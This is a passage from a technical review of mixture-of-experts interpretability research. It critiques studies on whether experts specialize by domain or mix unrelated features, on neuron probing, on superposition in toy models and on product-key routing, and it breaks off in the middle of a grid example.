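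| Expert | Theme | Share of its latents | Share of other experts' latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These contrasts are large, and the fields are much narrower than "code" or "mathematics". A study that counted tokens from GitHub would have grouped the Java and web experts together. But these are four examples out of 128 experts, and many others have less coherent labels. Expert 72 covers algorithms and muscle fitness, expert 3 covers Christian theology and role-playing games, and expert 111 covers Python programming contests and *Star Wars*. These combinations fit the opposing account of Lasy and colleagues, in which experts serve unrelated features.

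GPT-5.5 then sorted the 128 labels into 11 domains:

| Domain | Experts |
|---|---|
| Computing | 28 |
| Text form, such as punctuation and layout | 21 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 20 |
| Applied science | 18 |
| Language | 8 |
| Culture and recreation | 7 |
| Entities and identifiers | 7 |
| Safety and advice | 5 |
| Commerce | 5 |
| Society and law | 5 |
| Time and place | 4 |

Thirty-six experts fall under text form, language, or entities and identifiers, none of which is a subject. A study that used only subject labels would have missed these groups.

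The number of domains means little, because the prompt specified 6 to 13 groups, with about 10 suggested. It also limited each expert to one domain, so expert 111 counts only as computing. But the domains do group similar experts together. Of the 20 pairs of experts whose sets of latents overlap most, 19 are in the same domain, compared with 12.8% of all pairs. This check is not fully independent, because the shared latents also influenced the labels, but shared latents typically make up only about an eighth of each set.

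The sizes of the domains are harder to interpret. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that they reflect how much code and mathematics Qwen3's training data contained, an amount its developers have not disclosed. They may also reflect the autoencoder's own training data, a quarter of which was written-out reasoning. An autoencoder trained on more mathematics will probably have more latents for it. The autoencoder also performs worst at layer 30, where it fails to account for 25.1% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 12.6% in layer 4 and 7.6% in layer 46. The word clouds therefore omit whatever the experts contribute to that unexplained variance.

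### Can one expert replace six?

If one expert supplies half of a typical feature, it might be able to replace all the experts selected for a token. *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DeepSeek-MoE, which selects 6 of 64 experts per token and also has two shared experts. The paper compared the hidden state after adding only the highest-weighted expert's output with the state after adding all six outputs. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, reached 0.95 in some layers. Using one routed expert instead of six raised perplexity by only 5%.

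The similarity says little about the experts, because both vectors include the residual stream. Suppose the hidden state before the experts is (10, 0), the top expert adds (0, 2), and all six together add (0, −2). The results are (10, 2) and (10, −2), whose cosine similarity is

$$\frac{10 \times 10 - 2 \times 2}{10^2 + 2^2} \approx 0.92$$

even though the two contributions are exact opposites. Comparing the experts' outputs without the residual stream would be a much better test.

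The perplexity result is more relevant, but the 5% figure is ambiguous because the accompanying plot shows normalized log perplexity. If the 5% refers to the logarithm, a perplexity of 10 would rise by 12%, to 11.2. That would still be a small loss for removing five of the six routed experts.

The DeepSeek-MoE test doesn't show that the top expert accounts for most of the experts' contribution. When Engmann and colleagues left OLMoE with only the lowest-weighted of a token's eight experts, the loss also rose very little in the early and middle layers. They changed one layer at a time and used a different model, so the experiments aren't directly comparable. But other parts of a model may compensate for the loss of most experts, regardless of which one remains. A fair version of the DeepSeek-MoE test would also keep only the second or sixth expert and compare the increases in loss.

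### From a theme to a function

A word cloud shows an expert's theme but not necessarily its function. Expert 50 in Qwen3 dominates features for Java import statements. It might help the model recognize Java, recall library names or produce correct syntax, and the word cloud would look much the same in each case. The exact split doesn't settle this, because it stops at the layer's output and doesn't show how later layers use the feature. As a next test, Zhuo and colleagues propose removing an expert and checking whether the features it dominates degrade most.

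Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, ran a related test on Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. They used routing to choose a group of 16 experts for each of six areas, recorded their predictions, and then blocked each group. They counted a group as a module if blocking it did more damage in its own area than blocking random experts did, and at most a third as much damage in any other area.

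Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Blocking it raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80, compared with 0.43 on English, the next most affected language. The results for Spanish, mathematics and code depended on the choice of texts, measure or statistical standard. For example, blocking the code group had no detectable effect on the share of programming problems the model solved, but it made the model worse at predicting the text of both code and mathematics problems.

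The negative results may partly come from how the researchers grouped the experts. They appear to have chosen 16 expert numbers per area and blocked those numbers in every layer. But the same number refers to unrelated experts in different layers, so each group would miss many of the experts that matter most for its area and include others that have little to do with it.

More targeted tests show that some experts are necessary for particular answers. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) used differences between a model's answers in different languages to select experts for individual questions. Switching off the selected experts left GLM-4.5-Air unable to answer 69 of 381 questions in any language. Switching off experts selected for other questions had a much smaller effect. The study also suggests that one expert may store several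 distinct pieces of knowledge.

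## Does an expert do one thing or many unrelated things?

In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 50 mainly drives features for Java, while expert 72 drives features for both algorithms and muscle fitness. Lasy and colleagues argue that experts generally resemble expert 72. They distinguish two hypotheses:

- The *domain specialization hypothesis* holds that each expert handles one coherent domain, such as medicine, including the narrower topics within it.
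- The *superposed specialization hypothesis* holds that each expert handles a collection of fine-grained features that have little to do with one another. One expert they describe responds to both C preprocessor directives and the names of herbs and spices.

### Why unrelated features might share an expert

Language has far more features than a layer has experts. The autoencoders that Lasy and colleagues used for gpt-oss-20b have 131,072 latents, or about 4,100 for each of the 32 experts in a layer. Every expert must therefore handle many features under either hypothesis, and the two differ in whether those features are similar.

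Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect a single expert to handle dissimilar features. The first is that, as with superposition in neurons, features can share an expert with little interference if they rarely occur together. Bruises and diodes, for example, could share one more easily than bruises and bleeding. Training should therefore push the router to group features from different subjects.

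An expert processes each token separately, which weakens this argument. Two features interfere only if they are active on the same token, and features from one subject can appear in the same text but on different tokens, such as a feature for Java import statements and one for Java loops. Related features may also need similar processing, which would favor keeping them in one expert. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by content or by the processing they need.

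The other reason is load balancing. When training balances the load across experts within small groups of tokens, each expert can end up with a part of every subject. But that part could be the same in every subject, such as the commas, in which case the expert would still do only one thing.

### Eleven clusters out of twenty

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues looked for the latents that best predict the selection of each expert. The router selects expert $i$ when its score $s_i$ exceeds $\tau_i$, the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. They estimated how much a latent $f$ contributes to this margin as

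$$c_{if}(x) = z_f\, d_f^\top \nabla_x \big(s_i(x) - \tau_i(x)\big)$$

where $z_f$ is the latent's strength and $d_f$ is its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The gradient $\nabla_x$ shows how the margin changes as the hidden state changes, so $c_{if}$ is roughly the amount by which the margin would fall without the latent. They averaged the positive values over tokens that went to the expert and subtracted the average over tokens that did not. They then assigned each latent to at most one expert and kept the top 20 for each.

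A language model described each latent in words, and a standard algorithm, k-means, sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters of similar meaning. If an expert had one coherent domain, Lasy and colleagues reasoned, its 20 latents would fall into a single cluster. If its features were all unrelated, they would fall into nearly 20. The average was 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Assigning the latents at random to 50 clusters of equal size would give

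$$50 \times \left[1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right] \approx 16.6$$

The results lie about a third of the way from random assignment to a single cluster. Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts have some thematic coherence but still cover many separate topics. This is good evidence that experts don't each have one narrow topic. Its implications for broader themes are much less clear, because the count depends heavily on the clustering.

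With 50 clusters for all of language, mathematics would probably occupy several, such as geometry, algebra and LaTeX notation. An expert that handled all of mathematics and nothing else would score well above 1. With only five clusters, 20 random latents would nearly always reach all five, and no expert could score higher. Lasy and colleagues chose the number of clusters with a statistic that measures how well separated the clusters are, which need not reflect how broad a domain is.

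The random baseline is also uncertain, because k-means usually produces clusters of unequal size. If five of the 50 clusters held 60% of the latents, random assignment would give about 12.0, and the experts would look barely more coherent than chance. Shuffling the actual latents among the experts would give a better baseline.

Even an accurate count says little about whether an expert has a main theme. These two invented experts both score 11:

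| Expert | How its 20 latents are distributed | Largest theme |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in one cluster, 1 in each of 10 others | 50% |
| B | 2 in each of 9 clusters, 1 in each of 2 others | 10% |

Assigning each latent to a single expert could also make experts look more mixed than they are. If two experts both respond to mathematics but one has the stronger link to every mathematical latent, the other is assigned only its weaker and possibly miscellaneous features. The latents are grouped by the subject of their descriptions, so one for closing brackets in LaTeX and one for closing brackets in Java could land in different clusters, although an expert might process them identically.

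Lasy and colleagues also found that their routing predictions became less accurate when they kept fewer latents per token. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, the F1 score fell from 0.79 with 128 latents to 0.28 with one. They consider this consistent with experts that serve several concepts. However, an expert with a single domain could produce the same drop, because a token's strongest latent may represent its grammar while a weaker one indicates the domain.

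### Explaining an expert feature by feature

Their method for describing experts, RouterInterp, uses the same latents. For each of an expert's top 45 latents, it collects passages in which the latent is active, some where the router selects the expert and some where it does not. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, compares the two sets and writes one description of when the router selects the expert. Another model then uses the description to judge which of 100 new passages contain tokens that went to the expert, when 15 of them do.

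The table gives average F1 scores for descriptions based on different evidence. Accepting every passage would score 0.26.

| Evidence | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert contributes most | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Passages where its routing weight is highest | 0.42 | – |
| Latents (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp improves on the token list by a large margin, but that baseline only checks whether a token is on the list. The third row is a fairer comparison, because that method also has a language model read whole passages and write a description. RouterInterp's advantage over it in gpt-oss-20b is modest. Its descriptions are also far from complete. With one set of autoencoders, precision was 0.47, so more than half of the passages the judge accepted did not contain the expert's tokens.

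Describing an expert one feature at a time improves the scores, but this doesn't mean the features are unrelated. A list of 45 related features might also beat a short summary. The published example, a randomly chosen expert from layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, does look mixed. Its description covers bruises and other injuries, technical writing such as code and legal citations, the endings of brand names, and electronic components. But the description doesn't give proportions, so technical writing could make up nearly all of the expert's work, with injuries and electronic components as rare exceptions.

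### Different neurons for different domains

If an expert handles several unrelated things, it may use different neurons for each. Zhou and colleagues looked for such a division in six models: OLMoE, GLM-4.7-Flash and four Qwen models. They scored the importance of neuron $j$ for a collection of text $D$ as

$$I_j(D) = \lVert w_j \rVert_2 \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \big(g(t)\,a_j(t)\big)^2}$$

As before, $g$ is the routing weight (zero if the router does not select the expert), $a_j$ is the neuron's activity and $w_j$ is its column of $W_{\text{down}}$. A neuron can score highly through a few strong contributions or many weak ones. For example, if $\lVert w_j \rVert_2$ is 2, one token with $g\,a_j = 0.5$ gives a score of 1, and so do 100 tokens with $g\,a_j = 0.05$ each.

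Zhou and colleagues collected nine groups of 128 documents and split each group in half. For each half, they selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two halves of the same group shared 58–74% of these neurons, and different groups shared 15–24%, compared with the 6.25% overlap expected from random selection.

Routing alone could produce some of this difference, because groups that use different experts must also use different neurons. Zhou and colleagues calculated that if the neurons in each expert had the same order of importance for every group, the overlap between groups would be 29–49%, about twice what they observed. Different kinds of text therefore rely on different neurons even within the experts they share.

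They also checked whether vocabulary was responsible. They repeated the measurement using only token IDs that occurred in both halves of all nine groups:

| Model | All tokens: same group | All tokens: different groups | Shared tokens: same group | Shared tokens: different groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 72% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 20% | 73% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66% | 19% | 73% | 30% |
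| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 75% | 33% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58% | 15% | 74% | 36% |
| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 86% | 48% |

The overlap between groups rises, most in OLMoE, so vocabulary explains part of the difference. But 74–91% of the gap remains. The same token uses different neurons depending on the text around it. The domain counts lacked this kind of comparison, although this one covers only 6 to 11 token IDs in each model, which make up 9–16% of the text.

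### Mixed experts and mixed text groups

Zhou and colleagues found that the neurons important to exactly one group are concentrated in a minority of experts. In OLMoE, the experts in which a group was overrepresented made up 17% of all experts on average, held 72% of the group's exclusive neurons, and handled 30% of its routing assignments.

Those same experts handled 17% of the assignments from the other groups, almost exactly the share that 17% of the experts would get under even routing. In the other models, the corresponding experts received 85–98% of an even share from other groups. So an expert whose neurons make it look like a mathematics expert still handles nearly an even share of everything else.

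The nine groups do not correspond exactly to subjects, however. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese text each appear both as multiple-choice questions and as freer text, while code appears only as freer text. The Chinese groups differ from the others in language as well as content, and the multiple-choice mathematics group includes science questions. Format also has a large effect. Averaged over four sizes of neuron set, the two formats of one category shared only 35% of their neurons, compared with 61–67% for two halves of one group. The halves also come from the same datasets, so they share templates and wording.

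Subject or language still seems to matter. The 35% overlap between formats is about twice the average between different groups. Even among groups in the same format, same-group overlap exceeds different-group overlap by at least 40 percentage points. But the study can't show how far a group's distinctive neurons reflect medicine, for example, rather than the style of medical exams.

Zhou and colleagues also removed neurons to test whether they were necessary. Without the 10% of neurons most important to code, all six models scored at most 0.4% on two programming tests. Removing a random 10% lowered scores by at most 16 percentage points on any of the nine tests. The chosen neurons are clearly necessary for code, but they may be necessary for other things too, because the sets included neurons that several groups share, and each altered model was tested only on the group whose neurons it had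 lost.

### How much do the accounts really conflict?

Zhuo and colleagues say that the features of most experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B concentrate on a few themes, which could still be unrelated to each other. Their prompt for naming experts favored simple labels: it set a limit of nine words and instructed the language model to drop minor themes that did not fit. Even so, about 15 of the 128 labels combine themes with no obvious connection, such as mechanical engineering and plant anatomy, or financial news and weather forecasts. The prompt for RouterInterp had nearly the opposite instruction, to keep every distinct pattern. These instructions explain some of the contrast between the neat labels from Zhuo and colleagues and the long, mixed descriptions from RouterInterp.

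One expert could fit both accounts. For expert 76 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 59% of the sampled features concern arithmetic and polynomials, the lowest share among the four experts Zhuo and colleagues checked. Of 20 features picked at random from this expert, about 12 would fit that theme. If those 12 fell into three clusters and each of the other eight formed its own, the expert would score 11 in the cluster test. Zhuo and colleagues would say the expert has a readable theme, while Lasy and colleagues would count it as evidence for superposed specialization.

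The studies also examine different stages of an expert's work. Lasy and colleagues study features that predict when an expert is selected, while Zhuo and colleagues study features in the layer's output. An expert might receive tokens for many reasons and still make a similar contribution each time. Tests of expert labels suggest that this distinction matters. Herbst and colleagues generated labels from each expert's strongest contributions, and most scored above 0.8 when tested on other strong contributions. When Lasy and colleagues used the same labeling method but tested the labels on passages containing any token sent to the expert, the average score was only 0.38 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 in OLMoE. In OLMoE, 19% of the experts scored zero because their labels were too narrow.

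That drop exaggerates the difference, since the second test had a stricter judge and a smaller share of correct passages. But a drop makes sense if an expert's strongest contributions have more in common than all the tokens it processes do. Herbst and colleagues claim that a short label captures enough about an expert to be useful, not that each expert has only one meaning.

The two studies also used different models and layers. Lasy and colleagues ran their cluster test near the end of gpt-oss-20b and in the last layer of OLMoE, where the autoencoder left 22% of the variance unexplained, compared with less than 1% in layer 3. Zhuo and colleagues named experts in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses half as large a share of its experts for each token as the other two models do. Nobody has yet applied both methods to the same layer, so we don't know how much these differences matter.

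Researchers still disagree about how much of an expert's work its main theme accounts for. Lasy and colleagues expect an expert that often processes Spanish to do mostly other things. Zhuo and colleagues found that 87% of the sampled features of expert 50 concern Java, but they gave every feature equal weight, however often it was active. A thousand rare Java features could account for less of an expert's work than a hundred common features of other kinds. Neither study measured how an expert's work is divided in this way.

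### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would start with a random sample of the tokens an expert processes, instead of its strongest examples. Researchers could split the expert's contribution on each token into features, as Zhuo and colleagues do, and add up the contributions by theme. They would need to decide in advance how broad the themes are, and repeat the calculation with features shuffled among experts. The domain hypothesis would be right at that breadth if the largest theme supplied most of the contribution in most experts, and the superposed hypothesis would be right if it supplied little more than in the shuffled version. Repeating the test in the same layer for the features that predict when an expert is selected would show whether experts' outputs are more coherent than their inputs.

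A removal test could then show whether themes that look unrelated share a hidden function. Expert 72, whose themes include algorithms and muscle fitness, would be a good candidate. Researchers could remove the neurons in it that matter most for text about algorithms and measure the loss on both subjects, then do the same for fitness. They could compare each result with the effect of removing the same number of random neurons from the expert. If each removal harmed only its own subject, the expert would be doing two separate things. If either removal harmed both, the expert would probably be performing one operation that both kinds of text need.

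## Do more and smaller experts make a model easier to interpret?

If an expert mixes unrelated features because it has to cover too much, a model with more and smaller experts might be easier to understand. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument about performance. They reasoned that in a layer with only 8 or 16 experts, each expert receives tokens that require very different knowledge and has to store all of it. Several experts may also learn the same common knowledge, which wastes parameters.

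To separate the different kinds of knowledge, they cut each expert into $m$ smaller ones with $1/m$ of the neurons, and have the router select $m$ times as many. The layer keeps the same number of parameters and does the same amount of computation, but the router has far more selections to choose from. Cutting 16 experts into quarters raises the number from 120 to about 4.4 billion, the same as in OLMoE:

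$$\binom{16}{2} = 120, \qquad \binom{64}{8} = 4{,}426{,}165{,}368$$

They also turn some experts into shared experts, so that the others don't all have to store common knowledge.

A trained router may use few of the 4.4 billion possible selections. An expert's output is a sum over its neurons, so if the router always picked the same four quarters together with equal weights, they would act as one large expert. Splitting also gives researchers more to explain, because eight experts contribute to each token instead of two. Researchers can only find out by experiment whether smaller experts are easier to understand.

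### Experts that are hard to replace

Dai and colleagues tested whether the experts in their DeepSeekMoE model were redundant. The model had two billion parameters and used one shared expert and 7 of 63 routed experts on each token, each a quarter of the standard size. They compared it with a model with an older design, GShard, which used 2 of 16 experts, each 1.5 times the standard size. Both models had a loss of 1.808 on The Pile. For each token, the researchers blocked the experts that the router scored highest and let it choose from the rest. The loss rose more in the DeepSeekMoE model, so its experts were harder to replace.

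The two models lose similar shares of their selected experts in this test. Blocking the top sixteenth of experts removes one of the two GShard would have used and about four of the seven DeepSeekMoE would have used. But both models then run experts the router had ranked lower, and some of the damage may come from what those experts add.

In another test, they disabled the shared expert and activated one more routed expert instead. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, or from about 6 to 11 in perplexity. An ordinary model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on the same data, did better, with a loss of 2.060.

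The model depends on its shared expert, but an expert can be hard to replace without being easy to understand. The shared expert processes every token, so it is probably the least specialized expert in its layer. Conversely, if a layer had two identical experts for commas, they would be easy to understand, but deleting one of them would do little harm.

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained small models with different numbers and sizes of experts. They deleted one expert at a time and used the rise in average loss as a measure of that expert's specialization. The typical rise was smaller in models with more experts. Taken at face value, this would mean that adding experts makes each one less specialized.

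A simpler explanation is that the loss was averaged over all tokens, so deleting an expert that runs on fewer tokens tends to change the average less. If deleting an expert raised the loss by 0.1 on every token it processed, the average would rise by 0.05 in a layer that uses 4 of 8 experts, but only by about 0.003 in one that uses 4 of 128.

Their results on repeated data are more informative. In models with 128 experts, deleting an expert did about 2.3 times as much damage when the training data repeated the same text 32 times as when it had no repeats. In models with 16 experts, it did 1.1 times as much. The repetition also made the models much worse at predicting new text. The experts had presumably memorized more of their training data, which would make them harder to replace but not necessarily easier to understand.

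### Reading a concept from a single neuron

Herbst and colleagues measured something closer to interpretability: whether one can detect a concept by looking at only a few neurons. For a concept such as "this token is part of a fraction in LaTeX", they compared each neuron's average activity on tokens that fit the concept with its average activity on tokens that don't:

$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{fits}] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{does not fit}]\,\big|$$

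They kept the $k$ neurons with the largest differences and trained a probe to detect the concept from those neurons alone. If a model spreads a concept over many neurons, the probe should do poorly with one neuron and improve as $k$ grows. If a single neuron represents the concept, the probe should already do well at $k = 1$.

The study covered 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code, in six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones. For each concept, the researchers trained probes on every expert in the mixture-of-experts models and every feed-forward block in the dense models, and reported the best F1 score.

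Experts scored higher than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters. The advantage was largest at $k = 1$, where many probes on experts were already close to their best score. Scores were also higher in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts on each token. Mixtral, which uses a quarter, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth. Herbst and colleagues conclude that neurons become more monosemantic as routing becomes sparser. They suggest that the industry's move toward very sparse models could eventually produce fully monosemantic ones.

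A successful probe shows that a neuron distinguishes the concept from the other tokens in the sample, but the neuron might also respond to something the sample doesn't contain. The study also looked for the best neuron for each of 58 concepts, while OLMoE's experts have about a million neurons, so it provides little evidence about a typical neuron.

### How much of the advantage comes from the method?

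The comparison favors experts for reasons unrelated to how clearly their neurons represent concepts. One reason is that the best probe is chosen from more candidates, with 32 feed-forward blocks in the dense model OLMo-7B, 1,024 experts in OLMoE, and 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Herbst and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, so they apparently used the same test scores to pick the best expert and to report how good it was. The more candidates there are, the more likely one is to score well by luck.

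Each expert also has fewer test tokens, because the researchers used only the tokens that the router sent to it. They started with 5,000 tokens per concept and kept a quarter for testing. With even routing, this leaves about 1,250 test tokens for a dense block but only 78 for an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Scores vary more on small test sets, which raises the highest score further. The table shows how much chance alone would raise the highest score if every probe were really 80% accurate and all errors were independent.

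| Model | Candidates | Test tokens per candidate | Expected accuracy of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral | 256 | 312 | 86% |
| OLMoE | 1,024 | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 | 95% |

In this calculation, sparser models appear better even though every probe is equally good. The real effect is probably smaller, because probes differ in quality and the highest-scoring ones may actually be better. Luck would also raise scores at every value of $k$, so it explains the larger gap at $k = 1$ only if probes with more neurons have little room to improve. Still, choosing the expert on a separate set of tokens would have removed the problem.

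The router's filtering of tokens also helps the experts score well on probes. Suppose a neuron responds to both closing brackets and Korean text. If the router never sends Korean text to that neuron's expert, the neuron will score perfectly on a probe for closing brackets. Neurons in a dense model get no such help, because they process every token. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter, and their choice to test experts only on the tokens they receive is defensible, since an expert's neurons affect the output only when the expert runs. But the score then reflects both the router and the neuron. Testing the dense neurons on the same filtered tokens would show how much the neuron contributes.

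Filtering can also unbalance the test. The researchers started with equal numbers of tokens that fit the concept and tokens that don't, but they don't mention rebalancing them after filtering. If nine in ten of an expert's remaining tokens fit the concept, a probe that always predicted "yes" would get an F1 score of 0.95 without using the neuron, compared with 0.67 in a balanced test.

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, avoid this last problem by reporting balanced accuracy. This is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of tokens, so always answering "yes" scores only 50%. They probed OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral for 20 preferences that a user might request, such as a formal or casual style. Experts again did better than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, even at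 $k = 1$. The gap was wider when both models came from the same family.

An unbalanced test is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage. But Islam and colleagues also tested each expert only on the tokens it received, and they say they chose the best expert by its test score. They had about 100,000 tokens per concept, which makes a high score by luck less likely, although many of those tokens came from the same responses and so were not independent.

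Differences in size and training are harder to control for. A mixture-of-experts model has far more total parameters than a dense model with the same number of active ones. Herbst and colleagues therefore compare OLMoE, which has about 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token, with the dense model OLMo-7B. OLMoE still did much better, so total size doesn't explain its advantage. However, OLMoE has 1,024 candidates to OLMo-7B's 32, and the comparison doesn't control for training data.

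The trend with active fraction is less certain because the models come from different companies. Mixtral's experts may be less distinct because of upcycling rather than its higher active fraction. Mixtral was also the only model the researchers compressed to 8-bit precision.

### Superposition in toy models

Herbst and colleagues had a reason to expect sparser routing to help. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, had studied superposition in toy models, which are small enough for researchers to check how the model stores each feature. Their inputs had 100 artificial features. Each model had to compress these into 20 dimensions and then restore them. The dense model used all 20 dimensions together, while the others divided them among experts:

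| Model | Dimensions per expert | Experts used per input | Active fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 25% |

Chaudhari and colleagues measured how many features a model stored per dimension, where more than one indicates superposition. The dense model had the most superposition, and superposition fell as the number of experts rose. They argue that a feature in one expert can interfere only with other features in the same expert, so dividing the features among experts reduces interference.

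The trade-off was that the models with experts stored fewer features. The dense model reconstructed its inputs more accurately whether features were common or rare, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

The three models in the table have nearly the same active fraction but differ in the number and size of their experts. Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment therefore supports splitting experts, but it doesn't test whether using a smaller share of them helps. They nevertheless present their findings as evidence that a lower active fraction makes models more monosemantic, and Herbst and colleagues cite them for this.

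The size of the effect is also uncertain because of how they define the measure:

$$\text{features per dimension} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_e p_e\, \frac{\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of dimensions in each expert, and $\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of the expert's weight matrix, is roughly the number of features the expert stores. The paper describes $p_e$ both as the probability that the router uses expert $e$ and as the expert's average routing weight. If $p_e$ is the probability, its values add up to $k$, so dividing by $k$ gives an ordinary average. If it is the average weight, its values add up to 1, so dividing by $k$ would make the 20-expert model, where $k = 5$, seem to have only a fifth of its actual features per dimension. This doesn't affect the comparison between the dense model and the four-expert model, because $k = 1$.

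In another experiment, they did lower the active fraction by adding experts of the same size while using only one per input. Superposition again tended to fall. However, these models had only two or three features, and every added expert brought extra dimensions, which reduce the need for features to overlap.

Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" to mean that features show less superposition, not that each neuron responds to one concept. Two features in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so they don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features. The probes test single neurons, so the toy models don't directly confirm the probe results.

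Many experts in the toy models were not monosemantic even in this sense. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models with ten experts each, using a standard random initialization, and 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature free of superposition. Avoiding superposition is probably even harder in language models, where features vastly outnumber experts.

### Number, size and active fraction

People who say that "more experts" or "sparser models" are easier to interpret may mean any of three quantities: the number of experts in a layer, the size of each expert, or the fraction of experts active for each token. All three differ between Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The number of experts rises from 8 to 128, their size falls from 14,336 neurons to 768, and the active fraction falls from 25% to about 6%, so comparing such models can't show which change matters.

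Dai and colleagues at least partly separated the three by training models for comparison. Splitting experts while keeping the active fraction the same improved performance on benchmarks. So did making GShard's experts 1.5 times as large without changing their number or the active fraction. They also trained a DeepSeekMoE model that used 3 of its 63 routed experts instead of 7, and it outperformed the original GShard model, which had twice as many active expert parameters. They did not measure interpretability in any of these comparisons.

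Falke and colleagues also split experts without changing the active fraction in their small models trained on eight languages. As the experts became smaller, the best-performing models tended to separate the languages more strictly and use their experts less evenly. This suggests that the best balance between separating languages and using experts evenly depends on expert size. It does not suggest that splitting by itself makes experts more specialized.

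| Experiment | Number of experts | Size of experts | Active fraction | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE, splitting experts | Higher | Smaller | Same | Performance |
| GShard, enlarging experts | Same | Larger | Same | Performance |
| DeepSeekMoE, using fewer experts | Same | Same | Lower | Performance |
| Eight-language models, splitting experts | Higher | Smaller | Same | Routing purity, even use and loss |
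| Repeated-data models, adding experts | Higher | Same | Lower | Damage from deletion |
| Toy models with 20 dimensions | Higher | Smaller | Similar | Superposition |

Only the toy-model experiments measured anything close to how readable neurons are, and in those experiments the number and size of the experts changed together. The one experiment that changed only the active fraction measured performance rather than readability.

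Existing language models offer some evidence that the active fraction isn't decisive. Zhou and colleagues found neurons that matter for just one group of texts, and these neurons cluster in certain experts more strongly in some models than in others. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 83% of a group's neurons were in the 16% of experts where that group was overrepresented, about five times an even share. Qwen1.5-MoE has nearly the same active fraction, but 66% of a group's neurons were in 23% of experts, less than three times an even share. OLMoE uses about twice as large a fraction of its experts as either model and falls in between, at about four times. The number of experts doesn't explain the differences either, since OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE have almost the same number. Differences in training are a plausible cause.

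Dividing a layer into experts also does not guarantee groups that people would find meaningful. *EMO* (2026) reports that standard training produced groups of tokens with similar surface features or syntax, and that the tokens of a single document ended up in several groups.

A controlled test of interpretability would not be hard to design. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) compares a model that uses 2 of 64 experts with one that uses 4 of 128 experts, each half the size, and with a third that uses a different fraction of its experts. The comparison was meant to find the best learning rate and batch size, but researchers could use the same design to study neurons.

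Jha and colleagues have already trained suitable pairs of models. One of their models uses 4 of 8 experts, and another uses 32 of 64 experts that are each an eighth of the size, so the two have the same number of total and active parameters. Researchers could probe both for the same concepts, using the same number of candidate neurons and the same test tokens, and choosing the best neuron on a separate set of tokens. Any remaining difference would come from splitting the experts. However, these models are small and might not behave like large ones.

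## Can a model be designed so that its experts are readable?

Some researchers try to build readable experts from the start, instead of studying experts that developers trained for performance. Several of their designs split experts almost as finely as possible, with hundreds of thousands of experts per layer or only one neuron per expert. An ordinary router would then need a lot of computation, because it scores every expert for every token. With 262,144 experts and hidden states of 2,048 dimensions, the router matrix would have 537 million entries in each layer.

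### Selecting experts from a grid

Product keys make the selection much cheaper. Imagine the experts as cells in a grid of 512 rows and 512 columns, which has room for 512 × 512 = 262,144 of them. The router has a key, which is a learned vector, for each row and each column, so it stores only 1,024 keys. It turns the hidden state into a query vector and cuts the query into two halves, $q_1$ and $q_2$. The score of the expert in row $i$ and column $j$ is a row score plus a column score:

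$$s_{ij} = q_1 \cdot a_i + q_2 \cdot b_j$$

Here is an invented grid with three rows and three columns:

| | Column 1 (score 4) | Column 2 (score 3) | Column 3 (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (score 5) | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Row 2 (score 2) | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Row 3 (score 1) | 5 | 4 | 1 |

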